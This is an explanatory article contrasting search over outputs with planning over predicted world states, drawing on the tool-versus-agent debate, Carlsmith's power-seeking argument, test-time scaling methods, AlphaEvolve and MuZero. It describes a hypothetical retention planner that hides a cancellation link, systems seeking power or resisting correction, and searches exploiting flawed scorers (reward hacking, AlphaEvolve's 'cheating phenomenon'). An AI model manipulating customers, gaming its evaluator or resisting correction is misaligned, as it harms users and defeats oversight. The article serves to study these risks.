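# Search over output sequences and search over predicted world states: does risk depend on what an AI searches or on how much?

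## What is the difference between searching over outputs and searching over predicted states?

Many AI systems reach an answer or an action by search, which means they generate several candidates and choose among them by a score. A chatbot may draft a dozen replies and send the one that a second program rates highest. A chess program may work through thousands of lines of play before it moves a piece. The chatbot's replies are scored on their text, while the chess program scores future board positions that its move could lead to.

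Researchers worried about advanced AI have argued for more than a decade about how much this difference affects goal-directed risk. This is the risk that a system steers the world towards an outcome its overseers do not want, including by resisting correction.

### The parts of a search

Every search has candidates, a scorer and a search budget, and some also have a world model. The candidates are the texts, answers or action sequences the system chooses among. The scorer is the function, model, program or person that ranks them, and is sometimes called a verifier or a reward model. The search budget is how much searching the system does, measured in candidates, simulations or reasoning tokens (the word fragments a language model writes while it works on a problem). A world model predicts how an environment changes in response to an action, and can be learned or hand-written.

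In output search, the score depends on the candidate itself, with no prediction of what it will cause. In state planning, the system runs each candidate through a world model and scores the states that the model predicts. Write $x$ for the situation and $c_1, \dots, c_N$ for the candidates. Output search picks the candidate with the largest

$$s(x, c_i),$$

and state planning picks the candidate with the largest

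$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim M(x, c_i)}[u(\tau)].$$

Here $M$ is the world model, $\tau$ is a rollout (a predicted sequence of states), $u$ is its score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the rollouts that $M$ predicts. The budget $N$ can be the same in both kinds of search.

A search over predicted states differs from a search over outputs in that it uses predictions of each candidate's consequences to score it. The list of candidates can't distinguish the two methods, because the same candidate can appear in both. A reply to a customer, for example, is both a text and an action. Searches over predicted states can also list sequences, as MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, does with sequences of actions. So does model-predictive control, an engineering method that plans a few steps, takes the first and plans again.

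### Three replies to a customer

Suppose a customer writes to a company to cancel a subscription, and the company's support assistant produces three draft replies.

| Draft | Text quality | Predicted chance that the customer stays | Cancellation link |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.60 | shown |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.65 | shown |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.80 | hidden |

An output search and a state planner have the same three candidate drafts and the same budget of three. The output search scores text quality and sends the first draft. The state planner scores a predicted future 1 if the customer stays and 0 if the customer leaves. The three drafts have expected scores of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.80, so the planner sends the third.

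The missing link raises the planner's score only because the world model correctly predicts that customers who cannot find the link often give up. Nobody instructed the planner to hide anything, and its score has no term for hiding. In output search, the customer's behaviour cannot affect the score through such a prediction.

The alignment researcher Abram Demski points out in *Selection vs Control* that a search inside a world model can do only as well as the model allows, while the system's performance depends on the true consequences. If the third draft would actually drive customers away, the planner would send it anyway and lose them.

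A program can also predict consequences without a part that its engineers call a world model, which complicates the distinction. Suppose a scorer reads only the draft, but its engineers fitted it to records of which past customers stayed. It might score the three drafts 0.60, 0.65 and 0.80. Each score is a prediction about the customer, made in a single step, so the search is a crude form of state planning. A scorer fitted to the opinions of human raters is harder to classify, especially if the raters worked in the department that tries to keep customers.

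### The argument over tool AI

The question grew out of a slightly different one, which was why a powerful AI should act at all. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked this in a long exchange he began in May 2011 with the programmer Jaan Tallinn about the Singularity Institute, a group that wanted to make future AI "friendly". He reasoned that if a computer can work out what the world would look like after each possible action, its designers can have it report the result and stop.

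The exchange, edited by Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), contains a short program that illustrates Karnofsky's idea. The program turns the user's request into a utility function. It then predicts the outcome of every possible action from a fixed body of data, scores each outcome with the utility function, and reports the action with the highest score. Karnofsky called this a "Google Maps AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system competent across all domains) because Google Maps also scores several routes and displays the best one.

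Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, drew this distinction in general terms. A "tool" calculates which action would maximise some parameter and summarises the calculation for a person, while an "agent" makes the same calculation and then executes the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation, as they can in nearly all existing software. He saw no reason to expect trickery from such a tool, since it has no instruction to maximise anything through what it displays. He also thought the tool should be the default picture of how AGI would work.

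By the definitions above, Karnofsky's tool is a state planner, because it predicts an outcome for every action on its list and scores only those outcomes. His distinction concerns whether a system reports the result of its search or acts on it. The distinction between output search and state planning concerns the search itself, so a system of either kind can report or act. A navigation app and a self-driving car both plan over predicted states, but the app only reports a route, while the car drives it. Similarly, a writing assistant that ranks drafts by quality can show the ranking or post the best draft unasked. Whether stopping at the report reduces risk is a separate dispute.

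Karnofsky answered the objections he had met. Some people expected AGI to arise from a program that rewrites its own code and becomes an agent along the way. He thought a tool could rewrite its code a fixed number of times and come out as a better tool. Others feared that the scorer would need to gather data, which is already a kind of action. He replied that a tool takes its data as fixed and can openly recommend collecting more. If people built agents anyway in a race for power, he thought the remedy was security against those people.

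Tallinn disagreed and suggested that anyone could turn the predictor into an agent by adding a trivial outer loop that repeatedly queries it for the best next step and carries that step out. Karnofsky granted that this was "probably though not definitely" true. He also conceded that such a predictor would be enormously dangerous even without the loop, because it would help its user get whatever they wanted.

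In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern later criticized the idea on different grounds, arguing that competition will push tools towards agency for two reasons. The first is economic. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision, improving the program can at most double the speed, so firms will want to remove the human. The second is that a system that can choose what to do is better even at pure thinking, because thinking involves choices: which part of the input to examine, how long to compute, what to fetch from memory, which data to learn from, and even how to design the next network. An agent can also always imitate a tool by declining to act, so Gwern argues that in principle it never does worse, provided it has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

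These arguments concern what people will build and what will perform well, and they do not show that a tool is already dangerous. But the point about choices inside a computation does affect how state planning should be defined. If an output search has ten half-finished drafts and must choose which to give more computing time, it might predict which draft will turn out best and divide its time accordingly. This is a kind of planning in which the environment is the program's own computation. Demski describes existing algorithms that do the same thing when each evaluation takes a lot of resources. They model the landscape of possible scores and plan which point to test next. A useful definition of state planning therefore has to specify which environment the predicted states belong to. In the cancellation example, that environment is the customer and the company, so a search that predicts only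 the progress of its own drafts does not count as state planning.

Gwern would probably object to this distinction, because he denies that there is a hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment. His example is again Google Maps. Drivers change the traffic by following the app's directions, and routes that are best for each driver alone can slow the roads for everyone. This is a side effect, since the app chooses a route for one driver at a time, and the congestion its advice causes across the city does not make any route score higher. In the cancellation case, the effect on the customer is what raises the score. An output can do harm in either way, but goal-directed risk is about cases where the effect raises the score.

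### Search that has no future in it

Later forum discussions of optimisation gave a clearer example: gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. It adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce the network's error. This is a search, often a huge one, over settings of the weights. It does not search over possible futures of the world, and in ordinary training on fixed data it does not use them to score the weights.

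Doing a lot of search doesn't seem to be enough to make a system dangerous, since gradient descent does so and hardly anyone expects the training procedure to resist being switched off. The model it produces may be different. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) calls gradient descent the "base optimizer" and asks when training will produce a "mesa-optimizer", a model that is itself an optimizer with its own objective. A search over weights could therefore produce a model that searches over predicted states. The two kinds of search are also harder to separate when engineers train a robot's controller in a simulator, because the training score then depends on what the controller brings about in the simulation.

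The paper's definition of an optimiser, which Demski quotes, covers both kinds of search. A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through "possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies, or similar" for elements that score high on an objective represented within the system. A best-text picker and the cancellation planner both qualify, so one can't tell from the definition alone which of them to worry about. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimisation is "notoriously difficult to define".

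Demski proposes splitting the concept in two. A selection process can try out many options, get feedback on each and output one. A control process gets a single path through the world, and each choice affects later ones. A chess program does both, because it controls a real game by selecting among imagined continuations. In these terms, output search and state planning both use selection internally, but the state planner selects within a model of the thing it is about to control.

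Demski also recalls an older measure of optimisation, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, based on how small a target a process hits in the whole space of possibilities. If a search draws $N$ candidates at random and keeps the best, on average a fraction $1/(N+1)$ of the space would have scored higher. That is a quarter for three candidates and about a thousandth for a thousand. The formula measures how much a system searches, regardless of whether the score concerns prose or customers. Demski objects to the measure for a different reason. A selection process can produce and test any option in its space, but a controller takes a single path, so the rest of its space consists of things it might have done but didn't.

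Some systems steer without searching. A thermostat holds a room at a temperature without comparing alternatives. Demski thinks a guided missile may use a simple world model and still follow explicit formulae. He thinks such controllers could go badly wrong, though not through an explicitly planned betrayal.

### The hypothesis and its rival

One detailed account of what makes an AI system dangerous puts the world model near the centre. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is about systems that meet three conditions:

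- *Advanced capability*: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or business strategy, engineering and persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: they pursue objectives by drawing up plans and carrying them out, and they rely on a model of the world to do so.
- *Strategic awareness*: those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans.

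Agentic planning requires a system to use a model of the world to make its choices, and strategic awareness requires that model to represent power over people. A program that sorted a billion drafts by text quality would meet neither condition. The cancellation planner has a model of the customer, and it executes a plan if it sends the message it chooses, but its model does not represent power over anyone. Carlsmith includes these conditions because he thinks a suitably strategic planner will find power useful for almost any objective. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up. The conditions are premises in his argument, and he did not test them experimentally. They also include capability, so he does not claim that a world model is sufficient.

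The following sections examine a further hypothesis, that a system's goal-directed risk depends more on what its search scores than on how much it searches. On this view, switching the assistant from scoring text quality to scoring predicted retention changes what kind of system it is. Increasing its search from three drafts to three thousand mostly improves the prose if it scores text quality, or makes it more effective at retention if it scores that.

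The rival view, also an old one, is that the amount of search matters more. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky argued that even a machine that only answers questions must be a "powerful optimization process", because good answers are a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Gwern cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the claim that a system can find dangerously creative plans once its abilities are high enough. In his exchange with Karnofsky, Tallinn concluded that a powerful optimiser is safe only if it settles for a good enough value of its parameter instead of the maximum, and if its interactions with the environment are limited. Karnofsky answered that this argument had never made sense to him, except for programs designed to rewrite their own code or collect their own data.

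The cancellation example partly supports the rival view, that risk depends on how much an AI searches. If the assistant had produced only the first two drafts, the state planner would have sent the second, which scored 0.65, and the customer would have received the link. The harmful option appeared only with the third draft. The output search would have sent the first draft in either case, though with a large enough budget it might also find something strange, such as a draft that exploits a flaw in the quality scorer. A change of scorer and a change of budget also have no common unit, so their effects have to be compared over the range of budgets that people actually use. If the rival view is right, then somewhere in that range a large output search becomes more dangerous than a small state planner.

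## How does search over texts and answers work?

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it usually picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs, some better than others. Output search uses this variation by comparing either whole answers or their beginnings. Engineers call this test-time scaling because the extra computing happens while the model is answering and doesn't change its weights.

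A short arithmetic problem can be used to compare the main methods. A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, sells 30 and then bakes 6 more. How many rolls does the baker have? The answer is 24. Suppose a model writes four solutions and a reward model scores them from 0 to 1 (the numbers here and below are invented).

| Draft | Working | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 30 = 18, 18 + 6 = 24 | 24 | 0.80 |
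| B | The same sums, with less explanation | 24 | 0.60 |
| C | 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 30 = 18, 18 − 6 = 12 | 12 | 0.85 |
| D | 4 × 12 = 46, 46 − 30 = 16, 16 + 6 = 22 | 22 | 0.30 |

### Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-N is the simplest method. The program samples $N$ complete answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to a question $x$, scores each with a reward model $r$, and returns

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} r(x, y_i).$$

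Here best-of-N returns draft C, which is wrong. The reward model gives C the highest score, perhaps because C is neatly written, and best-of-N chooses by that score alone.

The method became common around 2020. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) cites early uses by Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 and Nakano and colleagues in 2021. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) credits Cobbe and colleagues with an early version, also from 2021, in which a trained verifier ranks the sampled solutions.

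Best-of-N succeeds only if the model writes a correct answer and the scorer then picks it. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses these two stages separately. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, at least one of $N$ samples is correct with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, which is about 89% for $p = 0.2$ and $N = 10$. Best-of-N would reach this accuracy with a perfect scorer. If the scorer is imperfect, the highest-scoring correct answer must still outscore the highest-scoring wrong one, so accuracy rises more slowly and can fall as $N$ grows.

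A variant called soft best-of-N relies less on the scorer. The program picks each candidate with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r(x, y_i)}$. When $\lambda$ is near zero, the choice is almost random, and when it is very large, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. With $\lambda = 10$, the program answers 12 about 59% of the time and 24 about 41% of the time. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies both methods.

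Majority voting needs no reward model at all. It returns the most frequent final answer, which *LATTS* (2025) writes as

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_j = a\},$$

where $a_j$ is the final answer of sample $j$ and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The baker's problem gives two votes for 24 and one each for 12 and 22, so voting gets it right. It would fail if the model misread the last sentence more often than it read it correctly. It also needs answers that can match exactly. Two emails to a customer almost never will.

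*Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) includes a weighted best-of-N, which combines voting and scoring by adding up the scores of identical answers. The two drafts that end in 24 total 1.40, against 0.85 for the one that ends in 12. Both voting and best-of-N can generate all their candidates at once, so the user waits only a little longer for a larger $N$.

### Choosing along the way

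These methods detect a mistake in the first line only after the model has written the whole answer. Beam search instead compares partial answers as the model writes them and drops the poor ones. Speech-recognition and translation programs used it long before today's language models existed.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, analyse a common form of it. The program keeps $b$ beginnings, called beams. It samples possible next tokens for each, scores every extended beginning, and keeps the best $b$. The score is the sum of the logarithms of the estimated token probabilities,

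$$Q(s_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \hat{\pi}(a_i \mid s_{i-1}, x),$$

where $s_t$ is the text after $t$ tokens, $a_i$ is the $i$-th token and $\hat{\pi}$ is the probability, estimated from the samples, that the model writes it. Ranking by this sum is the same as ranking by how probable the model finds the whole beginning. An external reward model comes in only at the end, to choose among the $b$ finished answers.

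Suppose beam search is applied to the baker's problem, with each line of working as one step and two beams. The model might write "4 × 12 = 48" with probability 0.80, "4 × 12 = 46" with probability 0.15 and something else otherwise. Beam search keeps the first two. After the second line, the best continuations have reached 18, with a total probability of 0.72, and 16, with 0.14. If the model then adds the last six rolls with probability 0.7 and subtracts them with probability 0.3, the path to 24 has probability 0.50, the path to 12 has 0.22, and the paths from 16 have less. Beam search has now dropped the wrong multiplication, but the two remaining paths are the workings in drafts A and C. If the reward model scores them as before, it picks 12 again.

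Beam search has its biggest advantage on long problems. Suppose the correct token has a probability of one half at each of 20 steps. A complete correct answer appears about once in a million samples, while a search that selects at every step has a one-in-two chance each time. He and colleagues prove a version of this advantage, but only if the correct text is more probable than its rivals at every length by some margin. Otherwise, pruning can lose the correct answer, because the search cannot recover a beginning it has discarded. They construct a case in which a search with one beam loses the best answer at least three times in four, however many samples it draws.

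Many programs now replace the model's own probabilities with a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. An outcome reward model scores only complete answers. According to *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Lightman and colleagues had people label individual steps in mathematical solutions and showed that discarding reasoning chains with faulty steps improved accuracy.

Tree search goes further and allows the program to return to a beginning it had neglected. The question is the root of the tree, and each possible line of working is a branch. On each pass the program follows branches down from the root, adds a new line where the written text runs out, scores the partial solution, and updates the average score of every branch on the way. A common rule for choosing the branch $a$ at a point $s$ is to take the largest value of

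$$\bar{v}(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(s)}{n(s,a)}},$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the branch's average score, $n(s)$ counts visits to the point, $n(s,a)$ counts visits to the branch, and $c$ sets how much the program explores. The second term is larger for branches with few visits. This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which grew up in programs that play the board game Go.

Suppose the step scorer gives "4 × 12 = 48" a score of 0.9 and "4 × 12 = 46" a score of 0.3, and that $c$ is 1. If the branches' average scores stay at these values, the program visits the first branch four times before it tries the second again. Further down, the scorer might give "18 + 6 = 24" a score of 0.9 and "18 − 6 = 12" a score of 0.2. If the program returns the finished solution with the best step score, it answers 24. To get this result, the scorer must compare each line with the question, because "18 − 6 = 12" is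 correct arithmetic and a scorer that checked only the arithmetic would accept it.

A program without a trained step scorer can judge a partial solution by completing it several times and scoring the results. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025) describes how such lookahead led to process reward models, which estimate the score of a partial solution directly. *LATTS* describes an intermediate method, where beam search continues each candidate by $k$ steps before scoring it, so that $k = 0$ is ordinary beam search.

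These methods can make up for a large difference in model size. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, guided by a process reward model, was about as accurate as the 32-billion-parameter version on three mathematics datasets. Mathematics suits this kind of search because its answers are short and definite, and a scorer can check each step.

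### The text as a state

Tree search over reasoning looks a lot like planning, and the mathematics that researchers use for language models makes the resemblance closer. They describe writing as a Markov decision process, the standard model of a series of choices in which each choice leads from one state to another. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines the state and action as

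$$s_t = (x, y_{<t}), \qquad a_t = y_t.$$

The state is the prompt plus every token written so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the old text with the new token on the end. The reward is zero until the model writes an end token, and then it is the score of the whole text. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses the same set-up and gives each transition a probability of 1. If the text so far is "4 × 12 =" and the action is to write "48", the next state is always "4 × 12 = 48".

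The formula for state planning from the previous section also applies here if the world model $M$ is the rule that appends a token and the rollout is a longer text. All four methods therefore formally search over states, but these states contain only text. If a support assistant appends "We are sorry to see you go" to a draft, the rule returns a longer draft and no information about what the customer will do. *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (2025) describes decoding in the same terms, with a reward that scores only the finished text, so a program that looks twenty tokens ahead still examines only possible continuations of its own draft.

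Search over texts is output search, but not because its transitions are exact. A chess program also has exact rules for how a move changes the board, yet it plans over predicted states because those positions belong to the game it is playing.

The steps are optional too. *CPGD* (2025) sets out a second description in which the whole reply is a single action, the episode ends immediately, and the transition drops out. Since the same system fits both descriptions, the presence of "states" and "actions" in a paper about language models is poor evidence that the system plans in any worrying sense. The second description covers only a single reply, though. In a longer conversation, the next state includes what the customer writes back, and the appending rule cannot supply that. A search that scored drafts by the later conversation would have to predict the customer's replies, which would make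 it state planning. (A language model can also write out such predictions itself, as in the systems that use one to simulate an environment.)

### Four kinds of scorer

If the transition rule contains no information about the world, the search can get such information while comparing candidates only through the scorer. Scorers differ a lot in how much they provide.

| Scorer | What it judges | What comes in from outside the text during the search |
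|---|---|---|
| Formal check | Whether a proof follows the rules of a logical system | Nothing |
| Test that runs the output | What a program does when it runs | The behaviour of a computer, and anything connected to it |
| Learned preference model | How well the text resembles what people preferred in the past | Nothing new |
| Live human rating | How a person reacts to the text | That person's reaction |

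The purest case of search over texts is the search for a proof that a proof checker will accept. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes the task as finding a certificate $\pi$ for a theorem $T$ such that $\text{Verifier}(\pi, T) = 1$. The result depends only on the theorem, the certificate and the checker's rules, so it would be the same on any working computer. This kind of search can be very capable. DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a score in the silver-medal range, although they took much longer than human contestants are allowed.

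Unit tests, the small checks that programmers write for their code, evaluate a candidate by running it. Testing a sorting function in a sealed environment is nearly as self-contained as checking a proof, because the same code returns the same list every time. If the test measures speed, the score also depends on the chip. If the code can reach a network, running the test can have effects far beyond the text, whether or not they influence the score.

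A learned preference model reads the text and returns a number. Khalaf and colleagues describe reward models as indicating, for example, which response a user would probably prefer. Such a model usually predicts how a person would judge the text, not what they would do afterwards. It is trained on human judgements, but once its weights are fixed, the search doesn't use anyone's reactions. Yu and colleagues used a scorer of this kind to choose among up to 512 answers that a small Llama model gave to grade-school arithmetic problems. Accuracy peaked at about 79%, then declined as the number of candidates grew. Other researchers use a general language model as the scorer, which is still search over text as long as the judging model only reads.

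When a live rater scores the candidates, each score depends on an event in the world, the reaction that the text causes in a person. A learned preference model scores the text without causing that reaction, even if the text, the question and the average rating are identical. Because the score depends on the rater's reaction, the search can create an incentive to influence the rater. Human raters are also too slow to read ten thousand drafts of a cancellation email, so the search budget stays small.

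### AlphaEvolve and measured outcomes

Programs that write and test other programs don't fit neatly into either kind of search, because their scores come from consequences that have already happened. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that works like this:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores.
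2. The system draws earlier programs and their scores from a database and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The system stores the result, and the loop starts again.

The database keeps a varied set of programs as well as the best ones, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea. Candidates first go through tests that need little computing, and only promising ones go on to harder tests. Even so, Novikov and colleagues say it is feasible to use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate.

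AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. Strassen's 1969 method, applied repeatedly, uses 49. The score is the number of multiplications, which the evaluator finds by running the program and inspecting its output, without predicting anything.

In a follow-up, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried the system on 67 mathematical problems. In most cases it rediscovered the best known solution, and in several it found a better one. They usually had it evolve programs that search for a mathematical object. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and is scored by the best object it finds. A single call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates. The amount of search was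 enormous, and all of it was for mathematical objects such as graphs and packings of shapes.

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which the search still exploited flaws in the set-up, such as an evaluator that checked only at separate points whether a function was positive. For one problem, they could go beyond numerical tests. AlphaEvolve found a construction, a second system called Deep Think wrote a proof that it worked, and AlphaProof turned the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. The proof for a harder, four-dimensional version was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

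Measuring outcomes requires trying each candidate, a drawback that predicting them avoids. For this reason, Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments. A version of AlphaEvolve for cancellation emails would have to send its drafts to real customers and count how many stayed. A state planner can reject a harmful draft without sending it, if its world model is good and its score counts the harm. It can also find, before any customer has complained, that hiding the link works.

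The method has spread quickly. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to computing on encrypted data with Google's AI chips, and only correct, high-scoring programs go back into the database. *CVEvolve* (2026) deals with programs that process scientific data and warns that a search can fit its development data too closely unless some data is held back for testing. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), a coding agent decides what to try next, whereas AlphaEvolve uses a fixed loop that people designed. A verifier still scores the results. According to Google DeepMind's company post *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system now regularly helps design the next generation of Google's AI chips.

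Some of these applications do involve prediction. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. According to the website AI Tech Connect (2026), the evaluator for scheduling was a simulation of how the data centres would be used. Google's Pushmeet Kohli wrote in 2026 that AlphaEvolve had shown potential to stabilise power grids "in simulations". The evaluator measures what happens in the simulation, which is itself a prediction about a data centre or a grid. If a search ranks scheduling rules by the data-centre states that a simulator predicts, it is doing state planning, even though its candidates are pieces of code and its loop is the same one that found the matrix procedure.

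## How does planning over predicted states work?

A state planner scores action sequences with a world model, which can be a one-line formula or a large neural network. The list of sequences can be short enough to check in full, or so long that the planner has to select which parts to check. The smallest examples come from control engineering.

### A cart on a track

Model-predictive control makes a new plan after every step it takes. Suppose a cart stands still at position 0 on a straight track, and a controller has to bring it to position 3. At each time step the controller chooses a push of −1, 0 or +1. The push changes the cart's velocity by that amount, and the cart then moves by its new velocity. Three pushes take it to

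$$a_1 + (a_1 + a_2) + (a_1 + a_2 + a_3) = 3a_1 + 2a_2 + a_3.$$

This formula is the entire world model. The first push counts three times because it affects the velocity for three steps.

There are 27 sequences of three pushes, so the controller can try them all. Two of them end at the target, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). A small charge for effort breaks the tie. If $p$ is the final position, the score could be

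$$u = -(p - 3)^2 - 0.1\,(|a_1| + |a_2| + |a_3|),$$

which gives −0.1 for (1, 0, 0) and −0.2 for (0, 1, 1). Every other sequence misses the target by at least 1 and scores below −1. The controller executes the first push of the winning plan, measures where the cart is, and plans three steps ahead again.

| Step | Position and velocity before | Best plan | Push executed | Position and velocity after |
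|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | (1, 0, 0) | +1 | 1 and 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | (0, 0, −1) | 0 | 2 and 1 |
| 3 | 2 and 1 | (0, −1, 0) | 0 | 3 and 1 |
| 4 | 3 and 1 | (−1, 0, 0) | −1 | 3 and 0 |

The cart stops at the target, although the score has no term for speed. The original plan would have reached position 3 at velocity 1 and rolled past it. By the second step, the controller's predictions extend one step beyond the end of that plan and include the overshoot, so the controller adds a braking push.

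Planning again also corrects for errors in the model. If the wheels slip on the first push and the cart stays at 0, the original plan would leave it there, because its two remaining pushes are both zero. A controller that measures the position again makes a new plan from 0. In Demski's terms, it controls a real cart, which takes only one path, by selecting among 27 imagined paths.

An output search could go through the same 27 sequences but score them on how closely they resemble what a human driver usually does. Changing the cart can distinguish the two searches. If someone loads it so heavily that each push has half the effect, and updates the model to match, all the predicted distances halve. Only (1, 1, 1) then reaches position 3, so the planner switches to that sequence. The output search returns the same sequence as before because its scores depend only on the pushes.

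### MuZero

Checking every sequence soon becomes impossible. An empty Go board has 361 points, so there are more than 46 million ways to play the first three stones. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero handled this with a tree search guided by a neural network, but it needed a simulator of the game's rules to work out the position after each imagined move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which needs no such simulator because it learns its world model from play.

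MuZero has three parts, which its designers train together:

- The *representation function* $h$ turns recent observations into a hidden state $s^0$, which is an array of numbers. In the Atari video games, the observations are the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them.
- The *dynamics function* $g$ takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: $(r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$.
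- The *prediction function* $f$ takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each possible next action and a value, which is the total reward to expect from there on: $(\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$.

Only $h$ takes input from the game itself. Everything after that happens among hidden states.

The search grows a tree from $s^0$. For each action $a$ at a hidden state $s$, it stores the number of visits $N(s,a)$, the average value $Q(s,a)$ that those visits found, and the prior $P(s,a)$, which is the probability that $f$ gave the action. A single simulation begins at the root and keeps choosing the action with the largest

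$$Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}\left(c_1 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b) + c_2 + 1}{c_2}\right).$$

Schrittwieser and colleagues set $c_1$ to 1.25 and $c_2$ to 19,652, so the last bracket stays close to 1.25 until a state has thousands of visits. The formula resembles the rule for tree search over reasoning steps but adds the prior. An action gets a high total if earlier visits produced high value estimates, or if the network gives it a high prior and the search has rarely tried it.

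Take a one-player puzzle that pays nothing until the end, after nine simulations (the numbers are invented).

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Up | 0.3 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Right | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.58 |

The tenth simulation chooses "up", even though "left" has the better average. From there it applies the same rule until it reaches an action that no simulation has tried. It then calls $g$ once to get the new hidden state and $f$ once to get that state's value and priors, and adds the state to the tree. Suppose the value is 0.85. The simulation uses it to update the average of each action on its path, and the average for "up" becomes (2 × 0.55 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.65. In games that award points during play, it also adds the predicted rewards along the path, counting later ones for slightly less.

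MuZero runs 800 such simulations for each move in a board game and 50 in an Atari game. It then picks its real move according to how often the search visited each one:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}}.$$

If 50 simulations split 30, 15 and 5 among three moves, a temperature $T$ of 1 gives the moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.25, the first move gets 94%. In Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues started training at a temperature of 1 so that the program would explore, and lowered it to 0.25 by the end. Visit counts are a steadier guide than average values, because a move with one lucky estimate has a high average but few visits.

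During training, MuZero takes stretches of its past games and runs $g$ through the five actions it actually took. It adjusts the three networks so that the predicted rewards match the observed ones, the predicted values match how the game went, and the priors match the visit shares from the search. Each search therefore improves the priors, which makes the next search more efficient.

The program matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and set a new record at the time on 57 Atari games, with a median score about twenty times that of human testers. The benefit of extra search depended heavily on the game. In Go, the trained program kept improving with up to ten seconds of search per move, although its searches in training took about a tenth of a second. In Atari, it already played well with one simulation, which means following the prior alone, and stopped improving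 at around 100. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the gains were smaller in Atari because the learned model is less accurate there.

### States that need not resemble the world

MuZero's hidden states only have to produce the right rewards, values and priors, a standard researchers call value equivalence. Training never compares a hidden state with the screen it represents, so the state need not contain enough information to reconstruct that screen.

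Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, give an exact definition. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and its value in a state $s$ is the reward it earns from there on, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i r_{t+i} \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right].$$

A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ if the value it predicts, $\tilde{v}_\pi$, equals the real value $v_\pi$ for every policy in the set. Its other predictions can be arbitrarily wrong. Suppose a flickering lamp beside the cart's track affects neither the cart nor the score. The model can predict the lamp's state wrongly at every step without making the plans any worse.

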